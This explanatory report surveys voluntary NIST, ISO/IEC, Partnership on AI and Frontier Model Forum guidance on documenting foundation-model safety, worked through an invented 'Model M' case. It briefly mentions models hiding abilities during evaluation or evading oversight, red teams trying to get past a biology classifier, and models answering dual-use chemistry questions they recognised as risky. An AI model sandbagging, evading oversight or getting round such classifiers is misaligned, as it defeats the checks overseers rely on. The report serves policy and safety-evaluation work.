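# Standards-body and industry guidance on documenting the safety of foundation models

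## Who writes documentation guidance and what force it has

Documentation guidance for foundation models advises the makers of large AI models on what to write down about safety and whom to show it to. Almost all of it is voluntary. Four bodies have written much of it since 2023: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency; a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two big international standards organisations; Partnership on AI, a non-profit with a mixed membership; and the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose only members are AI companies. None of them can compel developers to follow its guidance.

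### Terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The most capable ones are called frontier models. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and first makes it available.

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer sets out which capabilities it counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A system card (some companies say model card or model report) is the report a developer publishes with a particular model. It describes the model's tests and risks, as well as its safeguards, meaning the measures that stop or limit harmful use.

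*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft for NIST, uses "documentation artifact" for the record and "documentation process" for the activities and decisions that produce it. The process can change a developer's behaviour even if nobody outside reads the record. Writing the record brings together information that would otherwise stay scattered across teams, and the people who decide on a release can then use it.

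Records also differ by audience. Outsiders see an internal record only if the developer shares it or an auditor inspects it. Restricted disclosures go to a limited set of recipients, such as business partners or a government body, and public documentation is open to anyone. Developers have reason to keep the three separate because, as Amironesei and Dunietz point out, evaluation results that help a customer judge whether a model suits a task can also help someone with bad intentions.

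### The four bodies

NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, and Congress funds it. Its staff write a draft, publish it for anyone to comment on, and decide what to change. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented in the first round on its guidelines for misuse risk, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. For closer involvement, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits, and companies can sign joint research agreements.

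The long-standing Information Technology Laboratory and a newer center share the agency's AI work, according to a March 2026 briefing by NIST (2026). The center started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It got its latest name after an executive order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order leaves earlier documents unchanged and that the new term includes the existing legal definition of AI. So "SI" in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers the same technology as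 "AI" in the agency's older titles.

The center's legal status is less settled than the laboratory's. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Because the center has had no statute of its own, successive administrations have been able to rename and redirect it fairly easily.

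ISO and IEC handle AI through a subcommittee created in 2017, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its members are countries, each represented by one national standards body. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, with 40 published documents and 61 projects under way. Each standard is first drafted in a working group. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), participating countries and certain partner organisations appoint the group's experts, who act in a personal capacity and work by consensus. The national bodies then comment and vote on the drafts. Ordinary committee decisions need a simple majority of the participating members that vote, not counting abstentions.

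Groups that are not countries take part mainly as partner organisations, or liaisons. ISO's published list for SC 42 includes Partnership on AI, Consumers International and the OECD. The Frontier Model Forum is not on it, but its member companies, like any company, can nominate staff through a national body.

Membership fees and sales of standards fund ISO and IEC, so an ISO standard usually costs money to read, while a NIST publication is free. Employers mostly cover the experts' time. As an exception, SC 42 backed a request in April 2023 to make its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, free of charge (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

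The consensus process is also slow. SC 42 approved the project plan for its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in October 2020, and the standard came out in December 2023. NIST has responded with what it calls a "zero draft". Its staff gather comments, write as complete a draft standard as they can, and propose it to a standards organisation. The draft by Amironesei and Dunietz is one of these. It is meant to go first to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, and then to SC 42 if both committees agree. From that point NIST expects to be "just one voice among many".

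NIST states a less modest aim on its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists among the center's tasks working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The worry that the United States could dominate SC 42 has some basis, because the American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat and the chair is American. But the rules require the secretariat to set aside its national position, and the United States has only one of 49 votes in a ballot. American influence probably comes more from supplying a good first draft than from formal power.

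Partnership on AI (PAI) describes itself as a non-profit community of academic, civil society, industry and media organisations (Partnership on AI, 2023). Its guidance on deploying foundation models came out of a year of meetings and workshops with people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as from research institutes such as the Alan Turing Institute. PAI drafted the text from these discussions and opened it to public comment until 15 January 2024. Large technology companies paid for PAI's early years through multi-year grants, and its board at the time included people from Meta, IBM, Intel and the BBC. Companies that the guidance addresses were therefore involved throughout, though outsiders also contributed.

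The Frontier Model Forum's members are all companies that develop foundation models. The Forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" and draws on its members' expertise. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first members, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications* page lists finished briefs and reports but no drafts for public comment, so outsiders can first object only after publication. The Forum does comment on other organizations' drafts, including NIST's misuse guidelines in September 2024. Its members employ people who run biology tests for a living and can be specific about how to report them, while a committee of 49 countries may have to stay general. Those employers also have an interest in how demanding the resulting brief is.

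### Kinds of document and their force

The four bodies publish several kinds of text, and the names are a rough guide to their force.

| Kind | Example | What it contains | Force on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | NIST's misuse-risk guidelines | Practices for handling one kind of risk | Voluntary |
| Profile | NIST's Generative AI Profile | A general risk framework applied to one technology | Voluntary |
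| Management standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work | Voluntary, but auditors can certify it |
| Guidance standard | ISO/IEC 42005 | Advice on a single task, here impact assessment | Voluntary |
| Multistakeholder guidance | PAI's deployment guidance | Practices sorted by type of model and release | Voluntary |
| Issue brief | The Forum's briefs | Industry views and emerging practice on a narrow topic | None beyond its persuasiveness |

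The law firm Akin Gump (2024), in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, described the Generative AI Profile as a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for managing the risks of AI. Amironesei and Dunietz instead use "profile" to mean a set of additions that extends a documentation template.

Organisations can be certified only against the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Certification means that an accredited auditor has found in writing that the organisation conforms to the standard within a stated scope. Another SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI work, not whether any given model is safe.

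A voluntary standard can become binding when a contract or statute requires organizations to follow it. For example, a hospital group might buy access to a model only if the supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Once that condition is in a signed contract, a supplier that fails to meet it can be in breach. Legislators can also create an obligation by naming a standard in a statute.

Within a standard, the force of a sentence depends on its verb. ISO and IEC use four verbs in a fixed sense, and Amironesei and Dunietz adopt them so that their draft will fit the ISO process:

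- "Shall" marks a requirement, which an adopter must meet in order to claim conformity.
- "Should" marks a recommendation, which is advice an adopter can decline while still conforming.
- "May" marks a permission.
- "Can" states a fact about what is possible.

Suppose a standard on test results contained these sentences: "The developer shall report the score. The developer should report how many times it ran the test. The developer may withhold the questions. Readers can compare two scores only if the test conditions match." A developer could truthfully claim conformity without reporting the number of runs, but not without reporting the score.

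The foreword to the NIST draft stresses that "shall" carries no regulatory intent. The word limits what a voluntary adopter may truthfully claim and creates no duty for anyone else. The draft sets requirements for the finished document but only recommendations for the process behind it, so a developer could conform with an excellent document written in the last week before launch.

In a guideline or an issue brief there is usually nothing to conform to, and "should" has its everyday meaning.

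### The main documents since October 2023

- 24 October 2023: PAI releases its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for comment.
- 24 October 2023: the Forum publishes its first issue brief, on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.
- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems.
- 26 July 2024: NIST issues the final Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) and the first draft of its misuse-risk guidelines (NIST AI 800-1).
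- 31 July 2024: the Forum publishes early best practices for safety evaluations.
- 8 November 2024: the Forum publishes a brief on the components of safety frameworks.
- 15 January 2025: the second draft of the misuse-risk guidelines appears, as NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).
- 18 March 2025: the Forum proposes reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations.
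- May 2025: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment.
- July 2025: ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifying auditors, follows.
- 4 August 2025: the Forum reports on third-party assessments.
- Early 2026: NIST seeks comment on draft NIST AI 800-2, through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.
- 12 May 2026: the Forum publishes a brief on information sharing and incident reporting.
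- July 2026: NIST releases its draft templates for public documentation (NIST AI 300-1).
- 24 November 2026: NIST releases a draft on measuring uplift (NIST SP 2400-801), with comments due by 22 February 2027.

Several of the NIST entries are drafts. Developers can follow a draft, but its wording may change under them.

### Model M

An invented example, Model M, helps illustrate what this advice means in practice. It is a general-purpose frontier model that writes, codes and answers questions. Customers can use it only through an API, which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and receive an answer, so the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) stay with the developer.

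Before release, the developer runs a set of standardised biology tests, or benchmarks, on Model M. One score is high enough that the developer's staff cannot rule out that the model would help a novice do something dangerous. They want to know the model's uplift, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains as the assistance a model gives beyond what the user already knows. A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of uplift, because many people can't turn correct answers into working laboratory procedures.

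The developer adds a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones it flags as dangerous. It has good reason not to rely on the model's own refusals. When Scale AI, a testing company, tried roughly 30 frontier models on 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, the models answered in most cases even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Biology might differ, but the finding would worry a careful developer. The developer then decides to release the model with the classifier.

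The developer now has to write up a test result, a safeguard and a decision, and choose an audience for each. It could put the benchmark score in the system card, give government evaluators examples of requests the classifier missed, and keep the arguments from the release meeting in an internal record. It could also publish much more or much less.

Amironesei and Dunietz count only a model's architecture and parameters as the model, so their public template does not cover guardrail classifiers. It would therefore leave out the classifier that made Model M's release acceptable. NIST has asked reviewers whether to widen the scope, and how to do so without having to document entire AI systems.

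## Documentation in NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST's Generative AI Profile lists 212 suggested actions for managing the risks of generative AI, and 33 of them use the word "document" in some form. Most of the resulting records would stay inside the organisation. Only one action uses the word "publish", so a developer could follow the profile closely and still release a model without a system card.

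### The framework and its profiles

The profile builds on the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, which NIST published on 26 January 2023 for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. In a 2020 law, Congress had directed NIST to write it. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to one system at one stage of its life.

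| Function | What it covers | Actions in the profile | Of these, actions with the word "document" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and oversight | 58 | 7 |
| Map | A system's purpose, setting and possible effects | 39 | 8 |
| Measure | Testing and tracking of risks | 72 | 14 |
| Manage | Release decisions, responses and monitoring | 43 | 4 |

NIST splits each function into categories and subcategories. Each subcategory is a short statement of something that should be true of the organisation. Under Govern 1.6, for instance, the organisation should have the means to keep an inventory of its AI systems.

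A profile applies these statements to a particular setting, application or technology, taking into account the user's legal requirements, resources and risk tolerance. The generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, is titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) notes. NIST wrote it for anyone who builds or uses generative AI, including companies that train frontier models and banks that license chatbots.

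NIST defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The first is easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The others are confabulation (false statements made with confidence); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenisation; human-AI configuration (including over-reliance on a chatbot); information integrity (including misinformation); information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and the value chain (components from other suppliers).

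The actions are grouped under 49 subcategories, and each action has an identifier and tags for the risks it addresses. For example, GV-1.6-003 is the third action under Govern 1.6. The prefixes MP, MS and MG stand for the other three functions. NIST notes that not every action suits every organisation.

### The actions that ask for records

**Inventories.** Under GV-1.6-001, an organisation lists its generative AI systems in its general AI inventory. GV-1.6-003 lists suggested contents for each entry: where the data came from, known issues from bug trackers or incident databases, who oversees the system, and which version of which foundation model it uses. The inventory is most useful to a company that runs dozens of AI tools and has lost track of some of them, and less useful to a developer with one flagship model.

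About a third of the 33 documentation actions concern the origin of data or of AI-generated content. GV-1.2-001 covers policies for documenting the origin and history of training data, "while balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches". MP-4.1-004 covers data curation policies, but only "to the extent possible". These qualifiers let a developer record very little. MS-2.9-002 is more detailed and comes closest of all the actions to the contents of a model card. It lists a model's proposed use, assumptions, limitations, data collection, architecture, training algorithms and evaluation data, among other things.

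Before testing, a developer documents its plans for measuring risk (MP-1.1-003). It also documents the instructions it gave to red-teamers (MS-2.8-002), the assumptions and limitations of some benchmarks, including any leak of test questions into the training data (MS-2.11-001), and estimates of error in its metrics (MS-2.13-001). It records any risks that can't be measured quantitatively and explains why (MS-1.1-009). It then shares the test results with the people who can approve a release (MS-2.3-003).

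For third-party components, the profile advises organisations to document where they depend on outside data (GV-6.2-001), which incidents involved outside data or systems (GV-6.2-002), and how they adapted pre-trained models (MG-3.2-002). It also advises them to review the system cards and model cards of models they get from others (MG-3.1-005). No other action in the profile mentions system cards, so it never advises developers to write them.

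GV-4.3-002 lists the minimum fields for an incident report, such as the system, date, description, impacts and people affected. MG-4.3-002 extends record-keeping to errors and near-misses. Under GV-2.1-001, organisations set up procedures for telling affected people about incidents and performance through channels such as the AI Incident Database or CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities.

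The figure of 33 somewhat understates how much documentation NIST expects. The word "document" also appears in 25 of the 49 subcategories, so the framework already includes documenting the results of security and privacy checks, for example, even where no action mentions it.

Very little of this documentation reaches the public. Under MG-4.2-001, organisations monitor their systems and "publish reports" on performance, feedback and improvements. Under MG-4.1-005, they share transparency reports about updates with "internal and external stakeholders", which could mean a few large customers. GV-2.1-001 can lead to public incident entries. Users also need to see terms of service and acceptable use policies, but these are rules for users and contain no evidence about the model. No action involves publishing pre-release test results.

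The gap is widest for the most severe misuse. Of the 31 actions tagged with the CBRN risk, only MP-1.1-004 contains the word "document", and it concerns foreseeable illegal uses. The tags are a rough guide, since an action on recording release decisions is tagged only for information security but would plainly apply to biology too. Still, the CBRN actions mostly call for policies and tests, with little on what to write down afterwards. NIST's misuse-risk guidelines cover this subject separately.

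### Appendix A and the risks NIST left out

The profile emphasizes provenance because of how NIST wrote it. A public working group advised the agency, and NIST limited its attention to four "primary considerations", which Appendix A explains.

On governance, NIST mostly advises organisations to extend controls they already have, such as audits, data retention and whistleblower protection. Content provenance covers watermarks, metadata and other ways to trace where a text, image or dataset came from.

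NIST cautions that passing an exam designed for humans does not show that a system is reliable in that field, and that benchmark results may not carry over to real use. It suggests supplementing these pre-deployment tests with focus groups, field tests and red teaming by experts, members of the public or both. The results can inform release decisions and improve a system's documentation.

NIST said in the profile that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. The operators of public databases chose which incidents to track case by case, some of them by the amount of media coverage. NIST suggested that organisations consider writing guidelines for publicly available incident reports. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a workshop in May 2026, two years after the profile, drew more than 400 participants, and the agency's report on it lists the sharing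 of incident information among the areas for future work.

NIST also left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" and included only risks that had some empirical evidence in July 2024. It applied this criterion a little unevenly, because it included the CBRN risk even though the studies it cited had found that language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine.

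Developers of frontier models now test whether a model pursues goals they did not intend, hides abilities during evaluation or evades oversight. None of the profile's 12 risks covers such behaviour, so a developer that organised its system card around the profile would have no heading for these tests. A reader checking the card against the profile would not notice if they were missing.

Some general actions could still apply. GV-1.3-007 is a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, whatever the cause, and MS-3.2-001 is a process for spotting emergent risks. NIST also said future updates might add risks. It could include this kind of behaviour without changing its rule, because there is far more evidence about it now than in 2024.

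### Model M under the profile

Before training Model M, its developer would have followed GV-1.3-003 by writing a plan for testing CBRN capabilities and a policy for responding to the results. Under GV-1.3-002, it would have set minimum thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision. If it skipped both steps, its staff would now have no agreed way to interpret the model's worrying biology score.

The score goes to whoever can approve the release. GV-2.1-004 would also involve national security professionals, and MS-2.5-001 warns against extrapolating from narrow tests. If the developer has not studied how much the model helps real novices, uplift belongs among the unmeasured risks documented under MS-1.1-009, with an explanation. The profile does not describe how to conduct an uplift study, but NIST released a draft on that subject in November 2026.

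The classifier is in scope because the profile covers systems as well as models. Under MS-2.6-007, the developer regularly tests for ways around its safety measures. Under MS-2.5-006, it reviews its guardrails together with the reasons it first judged the system safe to deploy, which is only possible if those reasons were written down at the time.

Under MG-1.3-001, the developer documents the trade-offs, decision process and relevant measurements for risks that stay within its tolerance. If it concludes that the classifier makes the biology risk tolerable, for example, it records how it reached that conclusion. Under MS-4.2-005, it also records how red-teaming and other outside feedback affected the decision.

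This would make a decent internal file, but the public might see none of it. After launch, the developer would publish periodic reports under MG-4.2-001, which could discuss speed, complaints and bug fixes without mentioning biology. The developer would also decide whether to give government evaluators examples of requests the classifier missed.

### Tasks without a finished document

Critics can fairly object that NIST listed tasks without specifying a finished document. Two developers could both carry out MS-2.9-002, one with a spreadsheet and the other with a forty-page report, and neither would learn from the profile which parts to share with customers or the public. A different table layout might have helped. Le, who commented to NIST on its work under the 2023 executive order, submitted draft tables with a "Transparency and Documentation" column next to the suggested actions. NIST's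 final tables have columns only for the identifier, the action and its risks.

NIST built the profile for organisations to adapt. A fixed format that suited a frontier developer would be a poor fit for a bank with a licensed chatbot. Other bodies have done some of the adapting. For example, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches entries in the profile to the framework's own catalogue of controls, so a company already using the catalogue can see where the AI tasks fit.

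I find that a good defence of the profile as a management tool and a weak one for outsiders.

A company that says it "follows NIST AI 600-1" might have adopted 200 of the profile's actions or 20. This vagueness matters more now that some state laws name the profile. A developer could partly address it by publishing a table that lists each action by its identifier, with either the record it holds or its reason for skipping the action. NIST did not suggest this in the profile. Its 2026 draft template instead sets out the contents of a public document directly.

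### Revision and newer profiles

The July 2024 version of the profile is still current in late 2026. President Trump revoked the executive order that led to it in January 2025, but NIST kept the profile and still lists it on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

NIST says it is revising the AI Risk Management Framework, on which the profile is based, but it has not released a new version. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention the profile, and NIST has not announced a revision of it.

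Revising the framework would still leave the profile inconsistent with it. The profile reproduces the framework's subcategories word for word, including one on teams that reflect "demographic diversity", and has whole risk categories for environmental impacts and information integrity. Removing the word "misinformation" would be easy, since only three actions contain it and most of the provenance work would make sense without it. Dropping the information integrity category would require a much larger rewrite, because roughly a third of all the actions are tagged with it.

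NIST is developing two newer profiles, neither of which replaces this one. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile of the AI Risk Management Framework for operators of critical infrastructure. The other, the Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596), extends NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It was a preliminary draft when KPMG (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, described it in February. The profile is voluntary, but KPMG expects that regulators may come to use it as a benchmark for cybersecurity diligence.

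## Documentation in NIST's misuse-risk guidelines

For each recommended practice, NIST's misuse-risk guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) list records that could show whether a developer carried it out. The current text, the second public draft of January 2025, has 20 practices and 36 such records. It is much more specific about dangerous capabilities than the Generative AI Profile, but mostly lets the developer decide who sees the records.

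The guidelines cover deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as developing weapons, attacking computer systems, or making sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. They do not cover accidents. A model is in scope if it has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many tasks, and performs well (or easily could) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. It stays in scope even if safeguards prevent users from accessing its dangerous abilities, so Model M's classifier would not exempt its developer.

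### Practices and their records

The guidelines are organized into objectives, practices, recommendations and documentation items. An objective is an outcome to aim for, such as measuring misuse risk. Practices can help a developer achieve an objective, and the 94 recommendations explain how to carry out each practice well. Each practice ends with its documentation items.

| Objective | Practices | Documentation items | One of the items |
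|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | 3 | 7 | List of threat profiles |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | 2 | 5 | Steps to take if safeguards prove inadequate |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | 2 | 2 | Summary of security measures |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | 2 | 5 | Test results for each threat profile |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | 3 | 5 | Reasons for judging a release acceptable |
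| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | 5 | 9 | Policy on how outsiders can report flaws |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | 3 | 3 | Public transparency report |
| Total | 20 | 36 | |

NIST defines documentation as examples of information that could show whether and how a developer implemented a practice, and how effective and comprehensive the work was. For example, a list of a model's safeguards would show that the developer has some, and test results for a classifier would show whether it blocks dangerous requests. Practice 5.1 includes both kinds of information, but other practices include only descriptions. For incident response (Practice 6.2), the only documentation is a summary of the process and of who does what, although NIST also recommends drills, whose results would show whether the process works.

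Developers can replace a practice with one of their own, in which case NIST suggests a similar level of documentation and a rationale for why the alternative is at least as effective. For example, if Model M's developer paid a standing team of outside specialists to look for flaws instead of offering public bounties (Practice 6.5), it would record the team's terms and how the team reports flaws, and argue that the team finds as much as a bounty programme would. This improves on the Generative AI Profile, which lets developers skip an action without explanation, but it is still only advice because NIST says such documentation "can be used".

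The 36 records also don't cover everything in the 94 recommendations. For example, under Practice 4.1 a developer should measure how far its test questions overlap with the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. None of the records for that practice mentions overlap. A developer could write every record on the list, and readers still could not tell whether it had followed many of the recommendations.

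### From threat profile to release decision

Before training a model, the developer lists threat profiles (Practice 1.2), each describing a malicious actor, the task the actor wants to accomplish, how the model could help, and how harm would follow. The developer records the list, how it chose the profiles and judged their coverage adequate, and a plan for updating them. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST gives three examples of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Model M's biology score matters most for the actor with little expertise, who lacks the knowledge the model could supply.

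Later records depend on the list of threat profiles, because the developer organises its test results by profile. If the developer never considered attacks on crops, for instance, its test results could look complete without covering them. An outside reader is most likely to notice the gap by reading the explanation of why the list is broad enough.

For each profile, the developer then assesses how likely the harm is and how bad it would be (Practice 1.3). It considers the marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what the actor could already manage with existing models and other digital tools. In a second record, the developer compares its past predictions with the actual effects of similar models already in use. This would reveal consistently overoptimistic forecasts, but NIST suggests it only "when and if relevant and accessible".

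Practice 4.1 covers tests of the model's capabilities. The developer records the tasks it used for each threat profile, the results, and a representative sample of the test data. It describes each method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts, the settings for generating answers, and any other models that graded the answers. Such details can change a score considerably. For example, a model that can look things up or write code often scores higher on the same questions than one that can't.

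Few outsiders could reproduce the biology test on Model M. The developer ran it before adding the classifier, and customers can only use the model with the classifier in place. Outsiders would also need the questions, some of which may be too dangerous to publish. But an evaluator with special access could rerun the test, and under Practice 6.4 the developer describes how vetted researchers can get a version with fewer safeguards.

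The remaining record for Practice 4.1 is an analysis of how the test tasks relate to the capabilities and risks in question, including uncertainties and limitations. NIST warns that inexpensive early benchmarks may suggest a danger that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm. It therefore advises developers to use inexpensive tests mainly to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and to follow inconclusive or worrying results with more expensive and precise tests.

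Under Practice 4.2, the developer has a red team try to get around the safeguards. For each exercise, it records:

- the risks the exercise was meant to address and the goal it gave the team;
- who was on the team and what they knew;
- the resources, access and time they had;
- a high-level summary of the results, including how far the team succeeded and what the team itself made of the outcome.

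A red team's failure to break a safeguard means little without these details. Model M's developer would learn much less from two generalists failing to break its classifier in an afternoon than from four virologists failing in six weeks. The team's feedback is useful because its members may think the developer has read too much into the result. However, the developer writes the summary, so readers have to trust it to report any disagreement fairly.

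The developer then lists its safeguards and summarises any evidence that they work (Practice 5.1). It records the level of access each deployment gives users and the misuse risk it expects from that deployment (Practice 5.2). An API-only model gives users less access than a model whose weights anyone can download.

The single record under Practice 5.3, probably the most important of the 36, is the basis for deciding that the risk of misuse was adequately managed, including that it fell within the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST also recommends considering a margin of safety, a buffer between the estimated risk and the real-world risk that allows for attackers learning new techniques after release. It suggests a larger buffer for risks that are more severe or less certain. A developer could document the basis for its decision without mentioning a margin.

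### Public, restricted and internal records

Only one of the 36 records, under Practice 6.3, is marked for internal use. In it, the developer summarises possible limitations of its tests and safeguards, possible deficiencies in its risk management, and any errors it has found in its past disclosures. Keeping this record private may encourage staff to write it frankly, but it also makes outsiders less likely to read the most candid account of a developer's weaknesses.

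The transparency report, the policy on reporting flaws, and the safe harbour policy are public by nature. In the safe harbour policy, the developer promises not to sue or ban outside researchers who act in good faith. Bounty terms also have to reach the researchers they are meant to attract. The developer chooses the audience for most other records. NIST says the developer may need to limit what it shares when details are sensitive, for instance by sharing them only with national security authorities.

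Objective 7 contains most of the advice on disclosure. Under Practice 7.1, the developer regularly publishes a transparency report, updated for example with each major version of the model. The report should contain:

- the methods and results of evaluations before and after release;
- details of the safeguards, including how they differ between distribution channels;
- information about the training data that bears on misuse, such as how the developer filtered it;
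- steps that companies building on the model should take;
- relevant details of how the developer assesses risk and decides on releases.

Under NIST's guidelines, a developer should publish as much about its evaluations as it can without endangering public safety, and as much about its safeguards as it can without making them ineffective. Both limits are reasonable, but the developer applies them to itself, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a report is short for safety reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

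In Practice 7.2, NIST recommends that developers give other developers, companies that deploy the model, and others in the supply chain at least as much detail as the documentation sections describe. Read literally, this would mean sending nearly all of the 36 records to a developer's partners and competitors. But NIST qualifies the recommendation with "as appropriate," which lets developers share much less, and warns in a footnote against spreading classified or highly sensitive threat profiles. Under the practice, developers also document who received what kinds of information.

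Under Practice 7.3, on incident reporting, the developer defines which misuse events it will report, compiles verified reports in a standard format, and shares them with third parties such as incident databases and other developers. The documentation for this practice describes the process and gives one example of a reportable incident and its recipient, so a developer can complete it before reporting any incidents.

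The appendix on chemical and biological misuse is more specific about audiences. NIST lists information that may be useful to publish after a risk assessment, such as the general framework for creating threat scenarios, broad categories of actor, the approach to estimating risk, and how the developer chose its experts. It also lists information that may be better suited to a limited group, including detailed scenarios, risk estimates for specific scenarios, new routes to harm, and details of particular pathogens. The public would learn how the developer assessed the risk but might not learn how large it thought the risk was. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers also sort details of biological tests by audience.

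### Model M's file

If Model M's developer followed Practices 4.1, 5.1 and 5.3 conscientiously, its file would have six entries. The practices do not assign readers to these entries, so the readers in the right-hand column are one reasonable interpretation of NIST's advice.

| Item | What the developer writes | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) Tasks, results and sample data | The biology benchmarks, Model M's score on each, an older model's scores for comparison, and some sample questions | Scores in the system card; dangerous questions only for vetted evaluators |
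| 4.1(b) Method | Prompts, settings, number of runs, any tools the model could use, how the developer marked answers | Mostly public |
| 4.1(c) What the results mean | The tests measure knowledge and some reasoning, but not laboratory skill. The developer has not measured uplift and cannot rule out that the model would help a novice | Public |
| 5.1(a) Safeguards | Refusal training, and a classifier that checks requests and answers | General description public; exact settings internal |
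| 5.1(b) Evidence that they work | The share of dangerous test requests that the classifier blocked, the share of harmless ones it blocked by mistake, and the red team's results | Summary public; missed requests for government evaluators |
| 5.3(a) Basis for the release | The argument below | Full version internal; summary in the system card |

The release argument might run as follows:

> The developer would not release Model M without the classifier, because the model's biology score leaves open the possibility that it could seriously help a novice. Specialists tried for several weeks to get complete and accurate instructions past the classifier. They obtained fragments, which they judged would not have been enough for a novice. If this changes, the developer can update the classifier or suspend an account, because customers have API access only. The remaining risk is within the developer's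 tolerance. The developer will reconsider the release if anyone finds a reliable way around the classifier.

This is a decent argument, and a reader can see its weak points. After a worrying benchmark result, the developer skipped the more precise tests that NIST recommends in that case, and it discloses in entry 4.1(c) that it has not measured uplift. The claim about fragments depends on the specialists' judgement, which a reader could check against the description of the red team under Practice 4.2.

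The appendix on biology would add useful detail to the public entries. For automated benchmarks, NIST suggests that developers specify how they wrote the questions, how they controlled quality, and how closely the questions reflect real work. For expert assessments, developers can specify the experts' backgrounds and the marking scheme. If laboratory studies have already measured the uplift from an older model, NIST describes a cheaper option than a new uplift study, which is to compare the new model with the older one on related questions. A much lower score for the new model could be reassuring. Model M's high score probably rules out such reassurance, unless the older model scored even higher and its risks proved manageable.

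The sentence about tolerance is harder to check. The developer may have set its tolerance before training, or after seeing the score and wanting to release the model anyway. No record in the January 2025 draft would show which happened.

### Changes from the July 2024 draft

In NIST's first draft, from July 2024, Practice 2.1 was to identify a level of misuse risk that the organisation considers unacceptable, and the developer recorded these thresholds. In the January 2025 version, the developer instead matches safeguards to the capabilities it expects and records the procedure and criteria it used.

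| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 21 practices, 32 records | 20 practices, 36 records |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for unacceptable risk | Criteria for matching safeguards to capabilities |
| Capability tests | Tasks, methods and sample data | The same, with results added and more detail on methods |
| Red teaming | Results at varying levels of access, and the strategies tried | High-level summary, with the team's feedback |
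| Evidence for safeguards | Results of red teaming and other tests | Any evidence available |
| Transparency report | Recommended, but not listed as a record | Listed as a record |

The January draft is less strict than its larger number of records suggests. Several additions are valuable, especially the test results, the comparison of past predictions with outcomes, and the internal summary of deficiencies. But "any evidence available" lets a developer with no test results write very little. Losing the thresholds also weakens the record of the release decision, because without a written threshold a reader has nothing fixed to compare the decision with.

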